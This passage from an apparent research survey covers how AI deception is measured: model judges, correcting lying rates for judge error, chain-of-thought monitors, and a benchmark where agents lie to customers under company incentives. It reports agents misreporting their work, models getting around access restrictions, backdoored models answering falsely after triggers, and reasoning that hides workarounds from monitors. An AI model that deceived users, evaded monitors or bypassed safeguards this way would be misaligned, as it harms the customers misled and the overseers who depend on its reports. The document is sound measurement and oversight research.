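Researchers can also train a classifier on labelled examples instead of prompting a general model. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 such classifiers and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when truths and lies were equally common. Large language models did no better than simple statistical methods (about 79% and 80% after adjusting for other differences between studies). When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, average accuracy was about 84%, lower than the 90% a classifier would get by always choosing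 that class. Only 24% of the 6,136 models they reviewed had been tested on data from a different source.

### What people notice in AI statements

An AI system's account of its own work is easier to check than a stranger's hotel review, because the system often leaves a record of what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the conversations and tool records that preceded them in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%.

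Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes further than the record supports. The rate of unfaithful claims is not a lying rate, because some of these claims may be true, and the agent may have had no sign that others were false. In one case, the agent may simply have been careless. It added code to create missing database tables and reported that this would ensure the tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user complained, and found that the code was discarding every database command.

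There is little direct evidence on how often users catch such claims. Yang and colleagues don't give a figure, but we can make a very rough guess from the 1,221 examples of inaccurate self-reporting they started with, which Tang and colleagues had identified from users' objections. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions. If they found only those 1,221 examples, users objected about once in every 17 sessions, although more than a third of the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled were unfaithful. This would suggest that most unfaithful claims go unchallenged. However, the two studies may not cover the same sessions, and a user who says nothing may have noticed the problem and fixed it.

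Challenging a claim also takes effort. Yang and colleagues followed cases where the user objected and the agent admitted the problem. Resolving these took an average of 4.3 further user messages, and the agent spent almost 13 minutes responding and running tools.

Confidence probably makes a false answer more persuasive. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had models rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. Student volunteers, who did not see the ratings, then chose which of two deceptive answers to the same prompt they would be more likely to follow. They chose the answer with the higher defence rating in 78% of pairs.

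This is a correlation, and the more defensible answers may also have been better argued. Both answers in each pair were deceptive, so the experiment can't show how many readers would have spotted the deception or preferred an honest answer. Deceptive answers did not sound especially confident by default. On MASK items with a neutral instruction, the model Qwen3-32B gave its deceptive answers an average defence rating of 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for its other answers. After Asad and colleagues trained the model to favour unethical answers, the share of deceptive MASK answers with a high defence rating rose from 8% to 37%, even though the training examples never mentioned confidence.

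The evidence on prior trust is even more indirect. In KnownLieBench, a test from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), simulated customers caught about 72% of incentive-only lies at low trust and 32% at high trust, but this does not show how much trust affects real customers. None of these studies tests the effect of fluency by giving readers polished and clumsy versions of the same false account. Truth-default theory predicts that users will mostly believe a chatbot that gives them no reason for suspicion. This is plausible, but the theory's evidence comes from people listening to other people.

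### How well model judges match people

Before researchers rely on a model judge, they usually compare it with human labels on a small sample. For KnownLieBench, two annotators labelled 60 items using the dialogue and the relevant company policies. The researchers accepted a judge only if its kappa with the human consensus was at least 0.70 and the annotators rejected no more than 15% of its lie labels. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. GPT-5.1 had a kappa of 0.815, and the annotators rejected 9.3% of its lie labels.

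People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. For *Lies We Can See* (2026), annotators had to infer from game logs when an AI player was being deceptive. Kappa was 0.79 between human annotators and 0.71 between humans and a model judge.

In *LH-Deception*, the judge and the expert agreed on 15 of 16 rounds. Both treated an arithmetic slip as an honest mistake and a tenfold exaggeration with a false formula as deception. In the remaining round, the judge wrongly accused the agent of falsification for proposing a threshold that was not in its cited source. *LH-Deception* suggests that its judge may be slightly oversensitive, though one false alarm is hardly enough to tell.

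Asad and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano as their judge. Measured against the majority human label, its sensitivity and specificity were both 89%, so it showed no obvious bias toward either label. They left out items that the annotators found unclear, which probably made the judge look more accurate than it was.

Asad and colleagues also gave three other models the same instructions and the same 600 responses, which had been chosen so that GPT-5 Nano flagged half of them. Their agreement statistics imply that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 47%, GPT-5.6 Luna about 45% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only about 25%. On this sample, a researcher using Gemini would have reported about half as much deception as one using GPT-5 Nano. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed most closely, with a kappa of 0.80, but Asad and colleagues point out that agreement between judges doesn't show that the judges are accurate.

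Agreement with human annotators does not show that a model judge's labels are correct, because both may miss the same well-told lies. Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of the reports on automated lie detection used inferred labels, some of which came from human impressions, and they warn that such labels are prone to error. Human labels are much more useful when annotators can check statements against policies, logs or other facts.

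### Setting up a judge

Researchers must first decide whether to mention honesty to the judge. A judge asked only to summarise or grade responses may never consider deception, and GPT-4 did not when it wasn't asked to. Asking about deception reduces missed lies but tends to increase false alarms, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Telling the judge what share of responses are lies can help it catch more of them, but a researcher trying to estimate that share would have to assume it first.

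Researchers can sometimes avoid asking the judge about honesty, as MASK does by having a program compare the answers. This leaves less room for the judge's trust or suspicion to affect the result. But the judge will miss any lie about something other than the claim the researchers chose in advance.

Showing the judge a record of what the system did should reduce both missed lies and false alarms, because the judge no longer has to rely on tone or plausibility. But records can also cause errors. If an action is missing from the log, a true claim about it will look invented, and a judge may overlook a single contradictory line in a very long transcript. Even with the transcripts, Yang and colleagues could not determine what was wrong with 56 of the 395 disputed claims they studied. A judge limited to yes or no must guess in such cases. An "unclear" option avoids this, but if unclear cases contain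 more lies than the rest, leaving them out makes the estimated lying rate too low.

When the record includes the chain of thought, the judge may also mistake a passing idea for a plan. Asad and colleagues therefore instruct the judge to ignore deception that the model considered and abandoned. They also instruct it not to treat a mismatch between reasoning and answer as deception without further evidence, since the mismatch could be an error. Rules like these reduce false alarms, but they also cause the judge to miss models that deceive without writing down why.

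Another source of evidence is the model's own rating of how likely its answer is to be correct. Asad and colleagues compared these ratings for deceptive and other answers from two models, in the tests where nobody had asked for a falsehood. A randomly chosen deceptive answer was rated lower than a randomly chosen other answer 72% to 88% of the time, depending on the model and test. The method can help where there is no log, but it fails when training has changed what the model treats as true. Some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger rated those false answers about 85% likely to be correct.

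Researchers can also require a judge to quote the false claim. This should reduce false alarms, since a vague impression of dishonesty is no longer enough and a program can check that the quotation appears in the response. Yang and colleagues built a judge of this kind, FaithDetector, which identifies each checkable claim, compares it with the record and returns an excerpt with evidence and reasons. They compared it with a judge that was asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

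Both judges used GPT-6 Astra and had the same records. FaithDetector scored 93% and the simpler judge about 80% on macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each label and then averages the two labels' scores. FaithDetector also had a list of common ways agents misreport their work, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from checking and quoting individual claims. The same team wrote the list, labelled the reports and built the judge, so an independent test might show a smaller gain.

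Judges who must quote a false sentence can miss misleading omissions, which contain no such sentence. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. Cundy and Gleave reported in 2025 that a version of Llama 3.1 lied in 22% of its responses. A judge prompt with three possible labels instead of two raised the figure to 30%. Where the new prompt disagreed with an older two-label prompt, human annotators sided with the new one more often, especially on responses that left out important facts. But the new prompt also introduced false alarms, such as flagging a response that was imprecise but concealed nothing.

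Asad and colleagues allow for omissions by asking the judge to identify who would be misled and what false impression they would get. That seems a reasonable compromise for measuring deception in general, but requiring a quotation is better for counting only lies.

Hiding the model's name keeps its reputation from influencing the judge. Someone who expects a company's model to be honest may overlook its lies, while someone who distrusts the company may see lies that aren't there. Asad and colleagues hid the models' identities and the automated labels from their annotators, but did not test whether this made a difference. Hiding the name can also remove useful information, because a judge who knows that a model often lies has good reason to examine its statements more closely. But when the aim is to compare models, using that knowledge would partly build the judge's expectations into the data.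 Even without the name, a judge may recognize a model by its style.

Finally, a researcher can add known lies and known honest responses to the set that the judge labels. This shows how many lies the judge misses and how often it accuses honest responses, though it doesn't make the judge more accurate. With human judges, it can also change the errors it is meant to measure, because someone who keeps finding planted lies may come to expect them and accuse more honest responses. Similarly, participants in Street's trivia experiment believed fewer denials when they thought most players had cheated. A model judge that labels each response in a fresh conversation can't build up this expectation.

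Planted lies can also be too easy to detect. A model ordered to lie may do so more blatantly than it does in ordinary use, which would make the judge seem more sensitive than it is. Asad and colleagues cite a similar problem with detectors that use a model's internal activity or word probabilities. Cooney and colleagues found in 2026 that these detectors performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on lies requested in a prompt. Lies taken from real traffic and confirmed using logs make a fairer test, although this method is limited to lies that leave a trace.

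## Correcting a measured lying rate for the judge's errors

A researcher who knows how often a judge misses lies and how often it flags honest responses as lies can correct the measured lying rate for both errors. The correction estimates how many responses were lies but doesn't identify which ones.

### From lying rate to flag rate

Let π be the lying rate, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge's flags include the lies it catches, which make up a share π × Se of all responses, and the honest responses it wrongly accuses, which make up (1 − π) × (1 − Sp). So

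flag rate = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

This formula adds up accusations, much as the Park–Levine model adds up correct verdicts. The term 1 − Sp is the false-alarm rate, the share of honest responses that the judge flags.

Collecting the terms in π gives flag rate = π × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people (94.1%) and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people (96.9%). The formula corrects 5.3% to 2.4%, so more than half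 of the positive results were probably false.

### Why a truth-biased judge can report too many lies

Whether a judge that believes nearly everything undercounts lies depends on how common lies are. The table shows this for a hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%.

| True lying rate | Lies caught (share of all responses) | False alarms (share of all responses) | Flag rate |
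|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 4.95% | 5.35% |

This judge is strongly truth-biased in every row, calling at least 84% of responses honest. The measured lying rate is about half the true rate when 30% of responses are lies, but more than five times the true rate when only 1% are.

The flag rate equals the lying rate when the lies the judge misses are exactly as numerous as its false alarms:

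π × (1 − Se) = (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the crossover:

π = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Se) + (1 − Sp))

For this judge the crossover is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%. The judge overcounts lies when the true rate is below that and undercounts them when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for model judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

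Because of the crossover, the judge can understate how much more often a model lies on pressure tests than in ordinary use. If a model lies in 30% of responses on a pressure test and 1% in ordinary conversations, its true lying rate is 30 times as high on the test. The judge in the table would report 15.5% and 5.35%, which is less than a threefold difference.

In the extreme case, every flag is false. The top level of the five-level severity scale in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that its monitor has assigned that level only by mistake or in synthetic tests.

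### The GPT-5 monitor

OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's, with an estimated precision of 81% and sensitivity of 84%. OpenAI didn't give a specificity, but one can work it out from precision if the lying rate in the test data is known. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out the relationship, which in this notation is

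precision = π × Se / flag rate

Suppose OpenAI measured both figures on o3's ordinary traffic. Correct flags would then make up 81% of the 4.8% of responses flagged, or 3.9% of all responses. Since the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses, the true rate for o3 would be 3.9% / 0.84, or about 4.6%. The remaining flags, 0.9% of all responses, would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate among the 95.4% of responses that were not deceptive would be 0.96%, so the monitor's specificity would be about 99%.

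If the monitor has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate on gpt-5-thinking, that model's true deception rate is (2.1% − 0.96%) / (0.84 − 0.0096), or about 1.4%. The correction barely changes o3's rate but cuts gpt-5-thinking's by a third, because false alarms make up more of the flags when deception is rarer. About 55% of the flags on gpt-5-thinking would be correct. The correction would also raise the ratio of o3's rate to gpt-5-thinking's from 2.3 to 3.4.

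All of this depends on the assumption about o3's traffic. OpenAI does not report what share of the conversations in its test data are deceptive, and the false-alarm rate implied by the 81% depends on that share.

| Deceptive share of the test data | Implied false-alarm rate | Corrected rate for o3 | Corrected rate for gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 4.6% | 0.96% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
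| 8% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because a monitor with a 20% false-alarm rate would flag about 20% of honest traffic, and this one flagged under 5% of all traffic. Edwards and colleagues also use negative estimates to rule out error rates that could not have produced the observed result. So either deception was fairly rare in OpenAI's test data, or the honest conversations there were harder to judge than ordinary ones. In the second case, the monitor's false-alarm rate in real use is lower than the test suggests, and we can't calculate the true rates from the published figures.

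### When the human labels are wrong

Researchers measure sensitivity and specificity by comparing the judge's verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from people. If those people are truth-biased, they will label some lies as honest. When the judge correctly flags one of those lies, researchers will count it as a false alarm.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of this problem. A fifth of patients have the disease, and the reference test detects only half of them but never gives a false positive. The new test actually detects 80% of cases and, as the figures imply, gives a negative result for 90% of healthy people. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, the new test's measured sensitivity is correct at 80%, but its specificity appears to be 82%. If they tend to miss the same patients, its sensitivity appears to be 96%.

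The same numbers can describe a judge of AI responses. If the true lying rate is 20%, the judge flags 24% of responses. Correcting that figure with either pair of measured error rates gives a lying rate of 10%. The results agree because the correction recovers the rate that the human labellers would have reported, provided the labelled responses are a fair sample of the rest, and these labellers miss half the lies. Truth-biased labellers can also make the estimate too high if lies are rare and they accuse even a few percent of honest responses.

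An apparent sensitivity of 96% is particularly misleading because it makes the judge look excellent. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that reference errors unrelated to a classifier's own often make it look worse than it is, while strongly correlated ones can make it look better. Correlated errors seem likely in lie detection, since a well-told lie may fool both the person and the model. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested statistical methods of correcting for a flawed reference, and all of them performed poorly when the two sets of errors were correlated, a situation they were not designed for.

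OpenAI met a version of this problem when it checked GPT-5's factual accuracy, not deception. Humans agreed with its model grader on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the humans did. Treating the human labels as the truth would have counted some of the grader's correct judgments as mistakes. But inspecting only the disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the humans missed.

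### When a judge catches one model's lies more easily

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so measuring them once and using them for every model can bias a comparison. Suppose the judge's specificity is 99% for two models, but model B hides its lies better than model A. The judge will then miss a larger share of B's lies, and correcting B's measured rate with the sensitivity measured on A will underestimate how often B lies.

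| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True lying rate | 4% | 6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Flag rate | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Corrected with A's sensitivity | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Corrected with the model's own sensitivity | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Both the raw flags and the shared correction rank B as more honest, although it lies more.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with correct answers instead of lies. Two model judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Fiedler knew which answers were right. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's,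 and the correction magnified the difference.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before applying the same correction to them all. The shared correction can be wrong even if the judge's quality does not differ significantly between models. This happened on mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied but the shared correction showed Gemma clearly behind.

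OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show why this matters for deception. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that judged each model's chain of thought flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor and less likely to contain incriminating information.

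If false alarms are negligible, the flag rate is π × Se, so it halves if the model misbehaves half as often or if the monitor catches half as much. Astra's flag rate was 53% lower than Sol's. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour. If it caught only 37% of Astra's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. If it caught 60% of Astra's, Astra would have misbehaved about 38% less often than Sol.

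The system card identifies several ways a monitor could lose sensitivity. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. Specificity may differ too, because some of Sol's innocent reasoning there looked suspicious when it included hacks that Sol had tried and then reversed. Missing more cases from Astra and raising more false alarms about Sol would both make Astra look too good compared with Sol.

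The improvement in serious misbehaviour is probably still at least partly real. Actions such as deleting someone's data leave evidence outside the chain of thought, and Astra also did better than Sol on tests that scored the models' actions. For example, when a warning or access restriction blocked a task, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

The case is weaker for milder behaviour, such as overclaiming success, where the model's reasoning may be the main evidence that a false claim was deliberate. The monitor flagged low-severity behaviour in 19.5% of Sol's tasks and 13.6% of Astra's. If we ignore false alarms, the whole difference would be explained if the monitor were 30% less sensitive on Astra's tasks than on Sol's.

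### When the judge barely beats guessing

The denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags lies and honest responses equally often. In Markowitz and Hancock's experiment, models given a neutral prompt flagged about 1% of both the lies and the truths. Their flag rate would be about 1% whether everyone lied or nobody did, so no formula could recover the lying rate from it.

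A judge slightly better than that gives an answer, but a very uncertain one. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

where F is the flag rate, n is the number of responses the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known lies and known honest responses used to measure its errors. The three terms are the uncertainty in the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Because of the division by J², the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J. The average person judging strangers' statements has a J of about 0.09, which makes every sampling error about 11 times larger.

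When lies are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity. If OpenAI had measured its monitor's 0.96% false-alarm rate on 1,000 honest conversations, sampling error in that rate alone would leave gpt-5-thinking's corrected rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.1%. With 100 honest conversations, the interval would include zero. OpenAI did not publish the size of its test set.

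The HIV survey has the same weakness. Its specificity estimate is based on 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. With no false positives, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative. Edwards and colleagues report a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.4% estimate.

Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, about ten of each kind, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For a monitor like OpenAI's and a lying rate of 1.4%, the best split by their variance formula is about 19 honest responses for every lie. Researchers who mostly collect lies to test their judge may therefore be measuring the error rate that matters less for this purpose.

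### Reading what the judge did not flag

Checking a judge's flags by hand shows how many are false, but not how many lies the judge missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit by Battaglia and colleagues of a classifier that identified adverts for remote jobs. They drew 1,000 adverts at random and read the 26 that the classifier had flagged, nine of them wrongly. Nobody read the other 974. If 1% of those were for remote jobs, the classifier had missed about ten and caught 17, a sensitivity of 63%.

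Auditing unflagged responses fixes this, but it takes a lot of reading. If gpt-5-thinking deceives users in 1.4% of responses and the monitor catches 84% of those cases, only about one unflagged response in 440 is deceptive. Finding 20 of them would mean reading nearly 9,000 responses. The expert in *LH-Deception* needed about 11 minutes for each round, and at that pace the reading would take about 1,700 hours.

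A cheaper design is to sample flagged and unflagged responses at different rates and then weight the results. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 responses. Annotators read 100 of the flagged responses and find 60 lies, which implies 120 among all 200. They also read 500 of the 9,800 unflagged responses and find two lies, which implies about 39 among all 9,800. The estimated lying rate is 159 in 10,000, or 1.6%, and the judge's sensitivity is 120/159, or 75%. Without the weighting, the annotators would conclude that the judge had caught 60 of 62 lies, or 97%.

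That estimate depends heavily on the two missed lies. Finding one missed lie instead of two would raise the sensitivity to 86%, and finding three would lower it to 67%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem. Its researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but they struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their sensitivity estimates had wide intervals.

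### Planted lies and separate calibration

Measuring sensitivity takes much less work if known lies are planted among the responses. If a judge catches 84 of 100 planted lies, its sensitivity is 84%, with a standard error of about four points. OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage alongside a real coding task, then showed monitors the transcript with that instruction removed. Monitors that could see the model's actions caught far more of the sabotage than those that could see only its chain of thought.

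Planted lies may be too easy to catch, and they can't be used to measure the judge's false alarms. To measure those, researchers need honest responses typical of real use, including hard cases such as a chain of thought in which the model considers cheating and decides against it.

Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoids the ranking errors in Fiedler's study, but Fiedler notes that it doubles the annotation needed to compare two models. If the judge is poor, the corrected estimate can also still be too uncertain to be useful. For the biology questions, separate Rogan–Gladen corrections replaced the confident wrong answer with an estimate of −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53.

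A correction is valid on new data only if the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. The paper recalculated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the reviewed papers and drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The resulting interval includes uncertainty in the measured error rates, but not the possibility that the rates differ among the unlabelled pairs.

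### Using human labels to adjust the total

Newer methods, such as prediction-powered inference, correct the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The judge labels every response, and people label a random sample of them. Suppose the judge flags 5% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 500, people find lies in 4% but the judge flags 6%. The judge overcounts by two percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 5% − 2%, or 3%.

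A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this gives the same 3%, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the judge and gives the human-labelled rate of 4%. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. This makes PPI++ more stable than the Rogan–Gladen estimate when J is small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found PPI++ more efficient for yes-or-no labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

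PPI++ needs people to label a new random sample of responses for each model. It fails if they mostly label responses that already look suspicious, a problem that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes in its simulations. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimate because it still works when lies are more common in the labelled set than in real use, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. It is therefore the natural choice for a calibration set with planted lies, while PPI++ suits researchers who can label a random sample of the traffic they want to describe.

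*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that prediction-powered inference can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With the 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity worked out above for OpenAI's monitor and a lying rate of 1.4%, ρ is about 0.67 and the limit is about 1.8. Using the monitor would therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by slightly less than half at most.

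When lies are rare, a random sample also contains few of them. At that rate, 1,000 labelled responses would include about 14 lies. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses a similar problem with faulty code. Its method uses 1,024 labels where failures are more common, then works back to the rate for the model of interest. Its estimates matched direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000, whereas direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures in most of the test cases. For part of that work, the researchers could run the code to see whether it failed. Most lies have no equivalent test, so applying the method to them would still depend on labels from a fallible judge.

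## Whether AI lying is concentrated in a few models or situations

If a few people tell most human lies, a few models might tell most AI lies. A company could then avoid those models fairly easily. But if every model lied in the same kind of situation, switching models would achieve little, and the company would have to change the situation.

### What stands in for the person

It is much harder to say what counts as one AI system than what counts as one person. "DeepSeek V3" can mean a product line or a single version with fixed weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. The same version can behave differently under another system prompt, so the unit could also be a version together with its prompt. It could also be a deployment, such as a shop's refund assistant, which adds tools and a particular group of customers.

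The choice matters because versions of the same model can differ a great deal. In *LH-Deception*, which tests agents on long consulting projects, an AI auditor flagged 79% of interactions with the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 as deceptive, but only 34% with V3.1, released that August. An average of the two rates wouldn't describe either version accurately. Most benchmarks compare versions on the same prompts.

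One way to measure concentration is the top share, the share of all lies told by the most frequent liars. Suppose ten models answer 100 requests each. One tells 40 lies and the other nine tell five each, so the top 10% of models tell 40 of the 85 lies, or 47%.

The share of lies told by the most prolific liars doesn't show how much the situation matters. A researcher can measure that by splitting the variance, as Serota and colleagues did when they found that differences between people made up 58% of the variance in daily lies. Suppose models A and B each handle refunds and product recalls. If A lies in 10% of both kinds of case and B in 50% of both, all the variance is between models. If both lie in 10% of refund cases and 50% of recall cases, it is all between situations. But if A lies in 10% of refund cases and 50% of recall cases while B does the reverse, each model averages 30%, as does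 each situation, and all the variance comes from the interaction between them. Which model lies more then depends on the situation.

### Eighteen models with a reason to lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* describes KnownLieBench, a benchmark published in August 2026 that gives many models the same incentives to lie. An AI agent represents a company, and a customer asks it for something. A written policy, based on a real law or a retailer's published rules, determines what the company owes.

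The 112 cases cover eight domains: retail refunds, airline refunds, security deposits, subscription cancellations, billing disputes, health-insurance claims, vehicle recalls and debt collection. The customer is in the right in 64 cases. In the other 48, the company is right to refuse, which tests whether the agent and the judge can tell a justified refusal from a false one.

Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. A case counts towards the lying rate only if the customer is in the right and the model answers correctly. This excludes cases where the model denies a refund because it misread the policy. The 16 models with published results for this check each answered correctly in between 89% and 100% of the cases where the customer was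 in the right.

The model then talks to the customer under one of three conditions. In the incentive-only condition, its private instructions give it a business objective that favours the company, such as keeping the money in-house, and do not mention lying. In the instructed condition, the instructions are to deny the entitlement and invent a reason. The third is an honest control with no conflicting objective. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays the customer, who starts with low, medium or high trust and can look up the policy. Each model has 1,008 conversations, which cover every case under every condition and level of trust.

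The judge, GPT-5.1, receives the conversation and the evidence but not the agent's private instructions, and it has to quote any false claim. A program then counts a lie only if the quotation matches something the agent wrote. In the honest control, none of the 16 models had a lying rate above 2.1%, so the much higher rates in the other conditions are mostly a response to the incentive or the order.

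The table shows lying rates with low-trust customers.

| Model | Incentive-only | Instructed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.2% | 96.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 44.2% | 96.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.5% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 32.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.8% | 96.9% |
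| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 92.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 26.0% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3.1% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 9.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14.4% |

When given only an incentive to lie, seven models lied in under 10% of cases and eleven in over 20%. If each of the 18 models handled the same number of cases, the four that lied most often would tell about 44% of the lies. If all the models were equally likely to lie, any four would be expected to tell 22%. With 64 cases each, luck would raise the top four's share to about 28%, which is still well below 44%, so the models differ by more than chance.

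The spread of lying across these models doesn't look much like the human pattern. In the American survey, 5.3% of people told half of the lies. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most frequent liar of the 18 models, makes up 5.6% of the group but would tell only 12% of the lies. Most people in the survey reported no lies and a few reported a great many, whereas more than half of these models lied often.

Part of the contrast arises because a model can't lie in more than 100% of its cases, whereas a person can tell 50 lies in a day. The average rate across KnownLieBench's 18 models in the incentive-only column is 24%. At that average, even a model that lied every time would account for only 23% of the total, so no single model could have told half of the lies.

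The gap between the two groups also depends on the level of trust. With high-trust customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 15.6% of cases, and the rates for Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 70B both fell to 21.9%. This narrows the gap from about 17 percentage points to about 6. A safer summary is that a few models hardly ever lied and most of the others lied in a quarter to a half of cases.

Trust had little effect on the average lying rate, which stayed at 24–25% at all three levels. The published incentive-only table gives 54 rates (18 models at three levels of trust), and differences between models make up about 99% of their variance. Each rate is an average over dozens of cases in eight domains, so that 99% leaves out variation between cases. In a single case the model either lies or doesn't, and with an average rate of 24.5%, the variance of that outcome is 0.245 × 0.755, or 0.185. The variance between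 the models' average rates is 0.035, which is 19% of that. Knowing the model is therefore much more useful for predicting its average rate than for predicting whether it will lie to a particular customer.

Some of the remaining variation is between domains. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B lied in many different domains, whereas GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever lied in most of them. Other models lied mainly in certain domains, but these differed from model to model, so lying was not concentrated in any single domain. The rates for individual domains are noisy because each domain has only eight cases where the customer is in the right. When the KnownLieBench researchers repeated the incentive-only condition for three models, the rate for a domain changed by nine percentage points on average.

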